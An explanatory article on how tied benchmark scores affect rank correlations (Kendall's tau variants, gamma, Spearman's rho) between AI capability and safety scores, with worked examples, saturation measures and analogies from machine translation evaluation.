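# Rank correlation between AI capability and safety scores when many models are tied

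## Tied scores and how rank correlations are computed

A rank correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. If two judges rank ten skaters, their rank correlation is 1 when their orders are the same and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders give a value near 0. The best-known coefficients are Charles Spearman's (1904) and Maurice Kendall's (1938). In AI research, the items are models, ordered by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

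AI safety researchers use these coefficients to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability. On a benchmark that records how often a model refuses to help with a crime, for example, a more capable model may score higher simply because it reads the prompts more accurately. The safety score then mostly repeats the result of a mathematics or coding test, and a developer can present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. This worry motivated the 2024 work of Richard Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing". The usual check is the capabilities correlation, which is the rank correlation, across a set of models, between the safety benchmark and a summary score of general capability. Researchers read a high value as a sign that the benchmark largely measures capability, and a low value as a sign that it measures something else.

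Ranks are better than raw scores for comparing capability and safety. A refusal rate and a capability index have no common unit, and it is far from obvious that a step from 98% to 99% is the same size as a step from 48% to 49%. A rank correlation stays the same under any rescaling that preserves order, whereas the ordinary (Pearson) correlation can change. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2026), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, add that a few outlying values can distort the Pearson correlation, and that it can be far below 1 even when one quantity completely determines the order of the other. Rank correlations avoid both problems, but only for continuous quantities, where two items practically never have the same value. Benchmark scores are discrete, and many models have the same score on safety benchmarks.

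### Where ties come from

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, has a typical case. Anthropic gave each model 300 election-related prompts that violate its usage policy and recorded how often the response was harmless. It tested each model on its own, through the programming interface (API), and in the consumer product Claude.ai, which adds standing instructions to every conversation.

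| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% (± 0.66%) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | not available |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two levels of safeguards, so the API column covers four distinct models. Three have perfect scores, and the fourth, Mythos 5.1, has the equivalent of one failure in 300 prompts. On Claude.ai every score is 100%, so those models cannot be ranked on this test.

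The most obvious source of ties is the ceiling, a benchmark's highest possible score. Two models that refuse every prompt tie, even if they might differ on harder prompts. In Anthropic's child safety test, three of five rows are at 100% on the API, and the other two are at 99.90% and 99.95%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% for robustness against users who try to override system or developer instructions. OpenAI has also dropped two older sets of prompt injection tests, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models had saturated them.

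Tests with few questions produce ties anywhere on the scale. A pass-or-fail test of n questions, run once, has only n + 1 possible scores, so ties become more likely as n shrinks. Anthropic's test of malicious computer use has 112 tasks, and Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 both refused 96 of them (85.71%). Repeated runs make ties less likely but don't rule them out. On 61 malicious coding requests, each run ten times, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both have a refusal rate of 90.7%, which must mean 553 refusals out of 610, since no other count rounds to that figure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page gives results for 81 models on a test of 100 blunt harmful requests, which the lab marks as saturated. The lab keeps intermediate grades as well as passes and failures, which makes the scale somewhat finer than 101 steps, but if most of the models score within a few points of the top, many must share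 a score.

Rounding can also create ties. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six models' results, to two decimals, from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five safety tests. On one of them, XSTest, GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 all have 0.97, though they may well differ in the third decimal. On SimpleSafetyTests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both have 1.00, and the other four models score between 0.92 and 0.99. HarmBench, also on the leaderboard, has no ties among the six models, whose scores run from 0.40 to 0.98. Rounded scores can also bunch just below the maximum. eWeek reported in May 2025 that most of OpenAI's models scored 0.99 on declining harmful prompts.

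Anyone with the underlying data can break a rounding tie by reporting more decimals, but a ceiling tie remains however many are reported. Readers of a published table often cannot tell which kind of tie it contains, because a printed 1.00 may be a perfect score or 0.996 rounded up.

### Saturation and noise

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart because their scores are near the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a numerical measure of saturation and applies it to 60 widely used text benchmarks. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the benchmark's ceiling, which the paper approximates with the best score so far. If the top models cluster at a low score instead, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new generation of models may end.

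Their index starts from the standard error of a score, the typical size of the error that comes from using a limited number of questions. For a score s (as a fraction) on n questions they take

SE(s) ≈ √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The textbook formula has n where this one has √n. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the number of questions on purpose, because a few benchmarks in their set are so large that their standard errors would otherwise be tiny and would dominate the comparison. The next step is to divide the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the standard error of that gap:

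R = (best − fifth) / √( SE(best)² + SE(fifth)² )

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The authors call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

For example, the best of the five API scores in the election table is 1 and the fifth is 0.9967. With 300 prompts, √n is about 17.3, so the fifth score has a standard error of 0.0139. The best score has a standard error of zero because s(1 − s) is zero when s = 1. That zero is an artefact of the approximation, since a model that passes 300 prompts may still fail the next one. R is 0.0033 / 0.0139 = 0.24, and the index is 0.94, which is very high saturation.

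Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% for those less than two years old to 54.5% for those more than five years old, though the trend with age is not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with larger test sets tend to be less saturated. The 60 benchmarks cover subjects such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so these counts do not estimate saturation among safety benchmarks specifically.

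The figure of 29 also depends on choices in the formula. Using the full n instead of √n lowers the index for the election table from 0.94 to 0.37, which is only moderate saturation. Akhtar and colleagues checked this sensitivity across their whole set. Switching to the full n hardly changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The cut-off of 0.7 is strict, however. It corresponds to a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors between the first and fifth models, whereas the usual 95% test fails to separate them at any gap below 1.96 standard errors. A benchmark can therefore have a "low" index of 0.03 even though that test can't separate its best model from its fifth best.

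Saturation in this sense concerns five models, but a capabilities correlation usually includes more. Suppose thirty models have scores on a benchmark, which gives 435 pairs of models. If the top five tie, only ten pairs are tied, and the correlation barely changes. If the top twenty tie, 190 pairs are tied. The coefficients below depend on the share of tied pairs, so a researcher has to calculate it for the set of models actually in use.

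Two scores can also differ by less than the noise without being exactly tied. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67%, and Anthropic's margin of 0.66 points extends to 100%, so the data give no good reason to think that the model is worse than the other three. A rank correlation still treats 99.67% against 100% as a full difference in order, with the same weight as 40% against 98%. Rounding the column to whole percentages would make those two scores tie. The number of ties in a table therefore depends partly on how many digits someone chose to print, and a table without ties can contain as little information about order as one full of them.

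### Counting pairs

Kendall's approach compares models two at a time. With n models there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher capability score also has the higher safety score, and discordant if it has the lower one. A pair tied on either benchmark is neither. Let P be the number of concordant pairs, Q the number of discordant pairs, K the number tied on capability, and S the number tied on safety. A pair tied on both benchmarks counts in both K and S. The common coefficients all have P − Q as the numerator but use different denominators.

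| Coefficient | Formula | Pairs in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | (P − Q) / N | all pairs |
| tau-b | (P − Q) / √((N − K)(N − S)) | geometric mean of the pairs untied on capability and the pairs untied on safety |
| gamma | (P − Q) / (P + Q) | pairs untied on both benchmarks |
| Somers' D of safety on capability | (P − Q) / (N − K) | pairs untied on capability |

Tau-a is Kendall's original coefficient. It cannot reach 1 when there are ties, because tied pairs count in the denominator but not in the numerator. Kendall later proposed tau-b as a correction, and most software now computes this version. Tau-b can reach 1 with ties, but only if the two benchmarks tie exactly the same pairs of models. Gamma, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, is Kendall's tau computed only on the pairs that neither benchmark ties.

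The sociologist Robert Somers proposed D in 1962 for cases where one variable is supposed to explain the other, so its value depends on which variable is treated as the explanation. Somers' D of safety on capability uses all pairs that differ in capability, and counts a tie in safety as a case where capability made no difference. Somers' D of capability on safety divides by N − S, which excludes pairs tied in safety. Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two.

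Capability summaries tend to average many tests and run to several decimals, so they seldom tie, and most ties are in the safety scores. When no pairs are tied on capability (K = 0), Somers' D of safety on capability equals tau-a, Somers' D of capability on safety equals gamma, and the absolute value of tau-b is the geometric mean of the absolute values of tau-a and gamma. A reader who has tau-b and the number of ties on safety can then work out the other coefficients without seeing the scores.

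### Averaging ranks

Spearman's method ranks the models on each benchmark and correlates the ranks. By convention, each tied model gets the midrank, the average of the ranks that the tied group would occupy. If five models tie for places 6 to 10 (counting upwards from the worst), each gets 8. The midrank can also be computed by comparing models directly, with a tie counting as half a win. It equals ½ plus the number of models with lower scores plus half the number with the same score, including the model itself. For each of the five, this gives ½ + 5 + 2½ = 8.

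Let a and b be a model's midranks on the two benchmarks, and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the average rank. Spearman's rho is

rho = Σ(a − m)(b − m) / √( Σ(a − m)² · Σ(b − m)² )

with each sum running over all the models. This is the Pearson correlation of the midranks. Names vary here, and the reader of a statistics paper has to watch for it. Pohle and colleagues call this version the grade correlation and keep the name Spearman's rho for a coefficient without the tie correction in the denominator, which stands to the corrected one roughly as tau-a stands to tau-b.

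Many textbooks give a shorter formula based on d, the difference between a model's two ranks:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n)

The short formula for Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), is correct only when there are no ties. If a and b are a model's ranks on the two benchmarks, d is their difference, and m is the mean rank, then Σd² equals Σ(a − m)² + Σ(b − m)² − 2Σ(a − m)(b − m). When all ranks are distinct, Σ(a − m)² and Σ(b − m)² both equal (n³ − n)/12, and the full formula, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, simplifies to the short one. A group of t tied models lowers the sum of squares on its benchmark by (t³ − t)/12, but the short formula still uses the value for distinct ranks. The error is clearest when ten models have distinct capability scores but all tie on safety. Every safety midrank is then 5.5, Σd² is 82.5, and the short formula gives a correlation of 0.50. The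 full formula gives zero divided by zero, which is correct because the correlation is undefined when the safety scores don't rank the models.

### Ten models by hand

In a hypothetical set of ten models with distinct capability scores, the five least capable models have distinct safety scores below 100%, which rise with capability. The five most capable models all score 100% on safety.

There are 45 pairs. The five tied models form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs among themselves, and the remaining 35 are concordant. No pair is discordant. So

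tau-a = 35 / 45 = 0.78

tau-b = 35 / √(45 × 35) = 0.88

gamma = 35 / 35 = 1

For rho, the capability ranks are 1 to 10, with a sum of squares around their mean of (1000 − 10)/12 = 82.5. The safety midranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 8 five times over. Their sum of squares is lower by (125 − 5)/12 = 10, which makes it 72.5. The cross-products also add up to 72.5: the five untied models contribute 41.25, and the tied ones 2.5 × (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5) = 31.25. Hence

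rho = 72.5 / √(82.5 × 72.5) = 0.94

If the top eight models tie on safety, 28 of the 45 pairs are tied and the other 17 are concordant. Tau-a falls to 17/45 = 0.38 and tau-b to 0.61, while gamma is still 1. The tie reduces the sum of squares of the safety midranks by (512 − 8)/12 = 42, from 82.5 to 40.5, so rho falls to √(40.5 / 82.5) = 0.70.

| Models tied at the top on safety | Concordant pairs (of 45) | tau-a | tau-b | rho | gamma | Short formula for rho |
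|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| five | 35 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |
| eight | 17 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 |
| all ten | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.50 |

No pair of models in any row of this table contradicts the link between capability and safety. The coefficients fall only because fewer pairs show the link. With eight tied models, a researcher who reported tau-a could describe the safety benchmark as largely separate from capability, while another who reported gamma could describe it as just another measure of capability. Both would be using the same data and correct arithmetic. Even choosing rho over tau-b, which many people treat as a matter of taste, raises the result from 0.61 to 0.70.

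Rho falls more slowly than tau-b as ties increase because a tied group removes a smaller share of the total in its formula. Five tied models out of ten remove 10 of the 45 pairs used in tau-b, or 22%, but only 10 of the 82.5 units in rho's sum of squares, or 12%. With eight tied, the losses are 62% and 51%. Rho and tau-b here are the square roots of the shares that remain. The uncorrected coefficient that Pohle and colleagues call Spearman's rho has no square root, so it is lower, at 0.87 with five of these ten models tied and 0.49 with eight. If a paper reports "Spearman's rho" without naming its software or formula, the value could be either version.

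As more models tie, the gamma of 1 is based on fewer pairs. With eight models tied, only 17 pairs are usable, and each includes at least one of the two weakest models. These pairs give no information about the order of the eight strongest models, which are usually the ones people care about. Gamma would still be 1 if the most capable model actually had the worst safety behaviour of the eight, as long as the benchmark could not detect it.

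The election table shows how fragile the coefficients become near the ceiling. Counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once leaves four models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as part of its most capable model to date, so this example ranks it first on capability and assumes that the other three have distinct capability scores, in any order. Three of the six pairs are tied on safety. The other three each compare Mythos 5.1, which is first on capability and last on safety, with another model, so all three are discordant. Tau-a is −0.50, tau-b −0.71, rho −0.77 and gamma −1. These values all result from Mythos 5.1 failing one prompt in 300. If it had passed that prompt, tau-a would be 0 and the other coefficients would be undefined. If the least capable model had failed it instead, every coefficient would have the opposite sign. A larger set in which almost every model scores 100% has the same weakness,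 because the few models that score below 100% determine the result.

Which of these numbers is right depends on how a tie between two models is interpreted. One interpretation is that the models are equal on what the benchmark measures. Past some level of capability, models refuse all the prompts, so further capability makes no difference and the coefficient should fall. This view leads to tau-b and midranks. Another interpretation is that a tie gives no information about order, which is a reason to leave tied pairs out, as gamma does, or to divide the coefficient by its attainable maximum, the largest value it could have with that many ties.

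Other researchers start from a hidden score, the score a model would get if the benchmark had no ceiling and recorded finer differences. They treat a perfect result as a censored measurement that gives a lower limit for the hidden score, much as a thermometer that stops at 50 degrees gives a lower limit for the temperature of an oven. On this view, the tied models do have an order, but the benchmark didn't record it. Still others would rather measure again than interpret the tie, which they see as a sign that the test was too easy or too short.

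## Counting tied models as equal, the case for tau-b and midranks

The simplest way to interpret a tie is to treat the models as equal. If two models refuse every prompt on a benchmark, they are equal on that benchmark, and any further difference between them is a guess. In the ten-model example with eight perfect scores, the more capable model has the higher safety score in only 17 of 45 pairs. In the other 28, it has the same score as the less capable one. A gamma of 1 would badly mislead someone who wanted to predict safety scores from capability.

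Counting tied models as equal requires only the recorded scores, so anyone can check the result from a published table. It also suits many decisions. For example, a company that requires a refusal rate of 99% before release does not need to rank the models that meet that threshold.

Counting tied models as equal doesn't settle which coefficient to use. Treating every tie on safety as a case where capability made no difference leads to tau-a, which is 0.38 in this example. Using tau-b, which is 0.61, requires a further argument.

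### Kendall's two situations

Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, compared two ways of handling ties in Spearman's coefficient, one from William Gosset (writing as Student) and one from Max Woodbury, and stated when each is better. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain how Kendall extended both to tau and when he thought each was appropriate.

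Woodbury's method, which gives tau-a, suits an observer who tries to recover a true order. The observer should have separated any two items they tied, so the tie counts as a failure and the pair stays in the denominator. Student's method, which gives tau-b, suits two observers who rank the same items when no true order is available. A pair that either observer ties shows neither agreement nor disagreement, so Kendall subtracted each observer's ties from that observer's part of the denominator. An observer who ties everything gets a tau-a of 0, the score expected from chance, and an undefined tau-b.

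Kendall recognised that items may tie because they "really are indistinguishable" or because the observer is "unable to discern such differences as exist". Urbano and Marrero point out that both coefficients assume the second reason. They leave truly equal items to future work, and suggest that an observer should then be counted wrong for ordering two equal items or tying two unequal ones. Kendall's work therefore gives less support for treating tied models as equal than the popularity of tau-b might suggest.

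### Breaking ties at random

Suppose a researcher breaks every tie at random, with each order of a tied group equally likely, and then computes tau on the complete rankings. The average tau over all possible ways of breaking the ties is tau-a.

To prove this, suppose each pair of models has the value +1 if it is concordant, −1 if it is discordant and 0 if it is tied. The values add up to P − Q. Drawing lots does not change the value of a pair tied on neither benchmark. For a pair tied only on safety, every draw can be matched with an equally likely one in which those two models swap places and the others stay put. The pair is concordant in one draw and discordant in the other, so its average value is 0, the same as before lots were drawn. A pair tied on both benchmarks also averages 0, provided the researcher draws lots separately for each benchmark. The average of a sum is the sum of the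 averages, so the average of P − Q does not change. No ties remain after a draw, so the denominator is always N, and the average tau is (P − Q)/N.

Urbano and Marrero illustrate the result with six items whose true ranks are 1 to 6. An observer ranks them 2, 4, 1, 4, 6 and 4, which ties three of them. The tie can be broken in six ways, which give tau values of 0.6, 0.467, 0.467, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.2, with an average of 0.4. Leaving the tie in place gives the same value, because nine of the fifteen pairs are concordant and three are discordant, and (9 − 3)/15 = 0.4.

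A program that sorts tied models alphabetically, or by their order in a file, gives the result for just one arbitrary ordering of the ties. In the six-item example, it could report anything from 0.2 to 0.6 with no sign of a problem.

Urbano and Marrero apply the same averaging to AP correlation, a relative of Kendall's tau that penalises mistakes more heavily near the top of a ranking. In their illustration, ties at the top reduce Kendall's coefficient from 0.89 to 0.87 but AP correlation from 0.88 to 0.79. A coefficient like this, chosen to focus on the strongest models, would be more sensitive than Kendall's to ties at the ceiling.

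### Tau-b as a correlation of signs

A better argument for tau-b comes from rewriting it as an ordinary Pearson correlation. List every pair of models in both directions, so that each pair appears twice. Let u be the sign of the difference in capability: +1 if the first model is more capable, −1 if it is less capable and 0 if they tie. Let v be the sign of the difference in safety. Reversing a pair reverses both signs, so u and v each have a mean of zero, and their Pearson correlation is

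Σuv / √(Σu² · Σv²)

A concordant pair adds 2 to Σuv, once for each direction, and a discordant pair subtracts 2. Tied pairs add nothing, so Σuv = 2(P − Q). Each pair untied on capability adds 2 to Σu², which makes it 2(N − K), and in the same way Σv² = 2(N − S). The twos cancel, leaving

(P − Q) / √((N − K)(N − S))

which is tau-b. Pohle and colleagues use the same correlation of signs to define tau-b for a whole population. With eight of the ten models tied, it is 34/√(90 × 34) = 0.61, as before.

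A tie now has its own value, 0, halfway between the values for "higher" and "lower". When two models differ in capability but tie on safety, the capability sign differs from its mean but the safety sign does not, so the correlation falls. Pearson correlation treats any pair of quantities the same way when only one varies, so we don't need to assume that observers failed to see a difference.

A pair of models tied on both benchmarks adds nothing to any of the three sums, so tau-b gives no direct credit for this agreement. The pair does avoid the penalty that tau-b applies to a tie on only one benchmark.

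Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Don't Pass@k* where two models are known to be equal. They propose a Bayesian method for scoring language models over repeated trials, and test it on simulated models before turning to real reasoning models. Eleven simulated models answer 30 questions with known probabilities of success, and two of them were deliberately given the same average, 0.3642. They compare estimated rankings with a reference ranking using tau-b, which they consider especially suitable when ties "reflect meaningful equivalences". Only one of the 55 pairs is truly tied. A ranking that ties this pair and gets the others right has a tau-b of 1, while one that separates the two equal models and gets the others right has a tau-b of √(54/55) ≈ 0.99.

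Hariri and colleagues warn that tau-a may underestimate a correlation when there are ties, and say that tau-b stops ties from inflating it. Both claims can be true because tau-b is never closer to zero than tau-a and never further from zero than gamma.

### Why midranks are averages

Midranks apply the same idea to Spearman's rho. A tied model's midrank is the rank it would get on average if ties were broken at random.

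Pohle and colleagues give a formula that connects midranks to the signs used in tau-b. A model's midrank is (n + 1)/2 plus half the sum of the signs of its differences from all other models. In the ten-model set with eight perfect scores, each top model beats two models and ties with seven, so its midrank is 5.5 + ½ × 2 = 6.5, the mean of places 3 to 10. Tau-b correlates the signs pair by pair, while rho correlates each model's total.

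Tau-b and rho also correct their denominators for ties in the same way. Tau-b excludes the tied pairs and rho excludes the spread among the tied ranks, so both denominators shrink to the variation that the benchmark recorded.

Without that correction, rho, like tau-a, equals the average obtained by breaking ties at random. A tied model's expected rank is its midrank, so random tie-breaking leaves the numerator unchanged on average but returns the denominator to its value for distinct ranks. With eight of the ten models tied, rho averages 40.5/82.5 = 0.49 over all tie-breaks, compared with 0.70 for the correlation of midranks.

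### Credit for correct ties in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of ties earlier, because they use rank correlations to test automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. A good metric should rank translations in the same order as human judges do. Under one common scheme, judges subtract 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so many translations get the same score.

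*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that the existing variants of Kendall's tau handled such ties badly and that metric designers could sometimes game them. If a coefficient leaves out tied pairs, a metric can get a perfect result by giving every translation the same score except one that is obviously terrible. Constant scores make a coefficient undefined, so if an evaluator computes one for each source sentence and drops the undefined ones from the average, a metric can also improve its result by giving constant scores on the sentences it handles worst.

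Their replacement was a pairwise accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success:

accuracy = (P + B) / N

where B is the number of pairs that both the humans and the metric tie. This comes close to the treatment that Urbano and Marrero had suggested for truly equal items. Many metrics produce long decimals and almost never tie, however, so Deutsch and colleagues added tie calibration. This procedure treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

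Suppose someone applied this measure to capability and safety in the ten-model example, where the capability scores are equally spaced and the top eight models tie on safety. Without calibration, the accuracy is 17/45 = 0.38. The best threshold treats models up to five places apart as equally capable, which gives 25 correct ties and 7 correctly ordered pairs, for an accuracy of 32/45 = 0.71. This doesn't show a strong link, because calling all ten models equally capable would score 28/45 = 0.62. Threshold ties also have a logical problem, which Urbano and Marrero had noted, because the first model can tie with the second and the second with the third while the first and third differ.

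The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose annual competition compares metrics, adopted the new accuracy in 2023. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that it was still the main measure for individual translations two years later, when the competition covered 16 language pairs. For whole translation systems, the organisers use soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for the statistical significance of the differences. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains that ties matter little at that level, because averages over many translations rarely coincide. Safety benchmark scores are also averages over many prompts, but they still tie because the models are at the ceiling.

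*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* cites 2024 work by Perrella and colleagues as finding tie calibration unreliable. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), Dilanni and Daniel Deutsch, who was first author on *Ties Matter*, object that the accuracy measure gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. On English–German data from 2024, a control metric that gave every translation of a sentence the same score had an accuracy of 0.429. BLEU, a long-established metric, had 0.431 and the best of the 26 metrics only 0.542, so most of each score came from the ties. Another control, which rated translations without seeing the source text, came sixth.

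Dilanni and Deutsch propose correlating the pairwise differences themselves, pooled over all sentences, whereas tau-b uses only their signs. Under their measure, the control that ignored the source text fell to 16th and the constant metric scored zero. On English–German data from 2023, two repeat rounds of human annotation ranked first and second, compared with fifth and eighth under the tie-crediting accuracy. However, the measure is sensitive to extreme outliers and depends on the scale of the scores. That is tolerable for translation scores but awkward for refusal rates and capability indices, where ranks were used because there was no trustworthy scale.

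### When equal scores mean equal models

Tau-b works best for measuring agreement between two measurements of the same coarse quantity. For example, two graders might label each model's behaviour safe, borderline or unsafe, or a laboratory might run the same short test twice. Ties then occur in both measurements for the same reason, and there is no reason to treat either ranking as more correct than the other.

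A capabilities correlation compares capability scores with safety scores, and usually only the safety scores have many ties. Tau-b then cannot reach 1, even if no model scores lower on safety than a less capable one. For example, its maximum is 0.61 when eight of ten models share a safety score and no capability scores are tied. Treating this shortfall as evidence that safety is separate from capability requires assuming that models with the same recorded safety score are equally safe.

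Near the ceiling, a tie may be almost no evidence that two models are equal. Suppose two models each fail 0.5% of the time, independently on each prompt. On a test of 300 prompts, the size of Anthropic's election test, they get the same score about 24% of the time. If one of them instead fails only 0.1% of the time, they tie about 25% of the time, so a tie on this test does not help distinguish equal models from models whose failure rates differ fivefold.

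Models that tie on one test can also differ on another. GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 tie on XSTest but not on HarmBench. This is weaker evidence because XSTest largely measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and models that are equal in that respect could still differ in others.

Treating tied models as equal is justified for claims about the recorded scores. If the eight most capable models all refuse every prompt, capability does not predict which of them will score higher on that test, even if they differ in ways the test doesn't detect. Capability may still affect how safely those models behave.

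## Leaving out tied pairs or rescaling to the attainable maximum

When eight of ten models share a perfect safety score, tau-b cannot exceed 0.61, however closely safety follows capability. Some statisticians regard this as a defect because they want a coefficient to reach 1 whenever the dependence is as strong as it can be, a property they call attainability. Tau-b and midrank rho often lack it. The usual remedies are to compute the coefficient without the tied pairs or to divide it by its attainable maximum.

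*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) illustrates the problem with a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Two of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. When both variables have only two values, tau-b and rho both equal the phi coefficient, which is 0.23 here, apparently a weak link. But if all 21 deaths had been among the unvaccinated, phi would still have been only 0.28. Dividing the actual value by this maximum gives Cole's coefficient, which is 0.83. Gamma, called Yule's Q when both variables have two values, is 0.86.

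Phi equals 1 only if the two events coincide, which here means that every vaccinated patient recovers and every unvaccinated one dies. The paper concludes that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event. That suits a classifier, whose predictions should match the outcomes exactly, but not a vaccine, which can work perfectly even if most unvaccinated patients survive. Likewise, capability could fully determine the scores on a safety benchmark even if most models pass everything.

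In *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*, Wermuth (2026) bases attainability on the principle that marginal distributions should not limit the values a measure of dependence can take. Marginal distributions describe each variable separately, so they carry no information about dependence. On a benchmark, for example, the number of perfect scores shows how easy the test is for a set of models, but not whether the capable models are the ones that earned them.

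### The largest possible values

Suppose n models have distinct capability scores, and some of them tie on safety in groups of size t. Tau-b is largest when every pair untied on safety is concordant. Its numerator is then N − S, and

max tau-b = (N − S) / √(N(N − S)) = √(1 − S/N) = √( 1 − Σt(t − 1) / (n(n − 1)) )

where the sum runs over the tied groups. The last step holds because a group of t models contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs.

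For rho, the sum of cross-products is largest when both benchmarks put the models in the same order. Each tied group then occupies consecutive places in the capability ranking, and the capability ranks of its members average to their safety midrank. The cross-products therefore add up to Σ(b − m)², the sum of squares of the safety midranks. Each group lowers that sum by (t³ − t)/12, so

max rho = √( Σ(b − m)² / Σ(a − m)² ) = √( 1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n) )

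With five of ten models tied, the maxima are √(1 − 20/90) = 0.88 for tau-b and √(1 − 120/990) = 0.94 for rho. With eight tied, they are √(1 − 56/90) = 0.61 for tau-b and √(1 − 504/990) = 0.70 for rho. The ten-model example reaches these maxima because it contains no discordant pairs.

The next table applies the formulas to thirty models, which form 435 pairs.

| Models at the ceiling (of 30) | Maximum tau-b | Maximum rho | Untied pairs | Untied pairs with both models below the ceiling |
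|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 330 | 105 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 245 | 45 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 159 | 15 |
| 27 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 84 | 3 |
| 29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 29 | 0 |

Rho can still reach 0.94 when half the models have perfect scores. Rescaling a rho of 0.20 in such a set raises it only to 0.21, so the attainable maximum explains little of the low value. Rescaling matters when nearly all the models have perfect scores. If 27 of 30 do, it raises a tau-b of 0.30 to 0.68.

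One large group of tied models lowers the maximum correlation much more than several small groups do. If ten models form five tied pairs, the maximum is still 0.94 for tau-b and 0.98 for rho, even though every model is in a tie. When capability scores tie as well, the maximum also depends on how the tied groups on the two benchmarks line up, and these formulas no longer apply.

### Gamma and a counterpart for rho

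If capability has no ties, dividing tau-b by its maximum gives

(P − Q) / √(N(N − S)) ÷ √((N − S)/N) = (P − Q) / (N − S)

which is gamma. For Kendall's coefficient, then, leaving out the tied pairs and rescaling are the same correction.

In their work on inference for rank correlations, Pohle and colleagues recommend gamma as the attainable counterpart of tau, citing a manuscript by Pohle and Wermuth. They call tau-b "inferior" to gamma because it reduces the attainability problem but doesn't solve it, though they include it because it is widely used. They see no simple attainable version of rho, so they settle for the correlation of midranks, which has the same weakness as tau-b.

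The choice can matter a good deal. Pohle and colleagues reanalyse counts of two plant species on 100 plots of rainforest in Trinidad, where tau-a is 0.12, tau-b 0.20 and gamma 0.30. All three suggest a mild tendency for the species to grow together, but gamma is two and a half times tau-a. The ratio of tau-a to gamma implies that only 41% of the pairs of plots are untied on both species.

Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, do offer an attainable version of rho, at the price of symmetry. They treat one variable as the predictor and the other as the outcome. With capability as the predictor and safety as the outcome, their asymmetric grade correlation is

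Σ(a − m)(b − m) / Σ(b − m)²

When capability has no ties, this coefficient is rho divided by its attainable maximum. It always lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 exactly when the safety score is a non-decreasing function of capability. Like gamma, it uses only pairs that differ in safety, but it weights each pair by the gap between the two safety midranks. The matching version of Kendall's coefficient is Somers' D of capability on safety.

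The loss of symmetry is unavoidable because dependence can be perfect in one direction but not the other. Capability may completely determine a coarse safety score even though models with the same safety score differ in capability. Walz and colleagues conclude that a coefficient that equals 1 if and only if the predictor determines the outcome cannot be symmetric.

Gamma is symmetric and can reach 1, but under a weaker condition: no pair may be discordant. Take three models with capability scores of 40, 40 and 60 and safety scores of 90, 100 and 100. The only pair untied on both benchmarks is concordant, so gamma is 1, even though the two equally capable models differ in safety. Both asymmetric coefficients are 0.5. Models rarely tie on capability indices, so this difference seldom affects a capabilities correlation.

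A better reason to prefer the rescaled rho is that it depends less on how finely a benchmark records its outcome. Walz and colleagues took pairs of normally distributed variables and sorted one variable in each pair into equally likely categories, using from two to about a million categories. The rescaled rho changed little, while the rescaled tau, which is gamma in this case, was clearly higher with few categories than with many. This evidence is only indirect for saturated benchmarks, because a ceiling puts one large group at the top instead of equal groups along the scale.

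### A ceiling as a spike of zeros

Insurers and weather forecasters have a similar problem at the other end of the scale. Most policyholders make no claims and many days have no rain, so the data have a spike at zero. Statisticians call such data zero-inflated.

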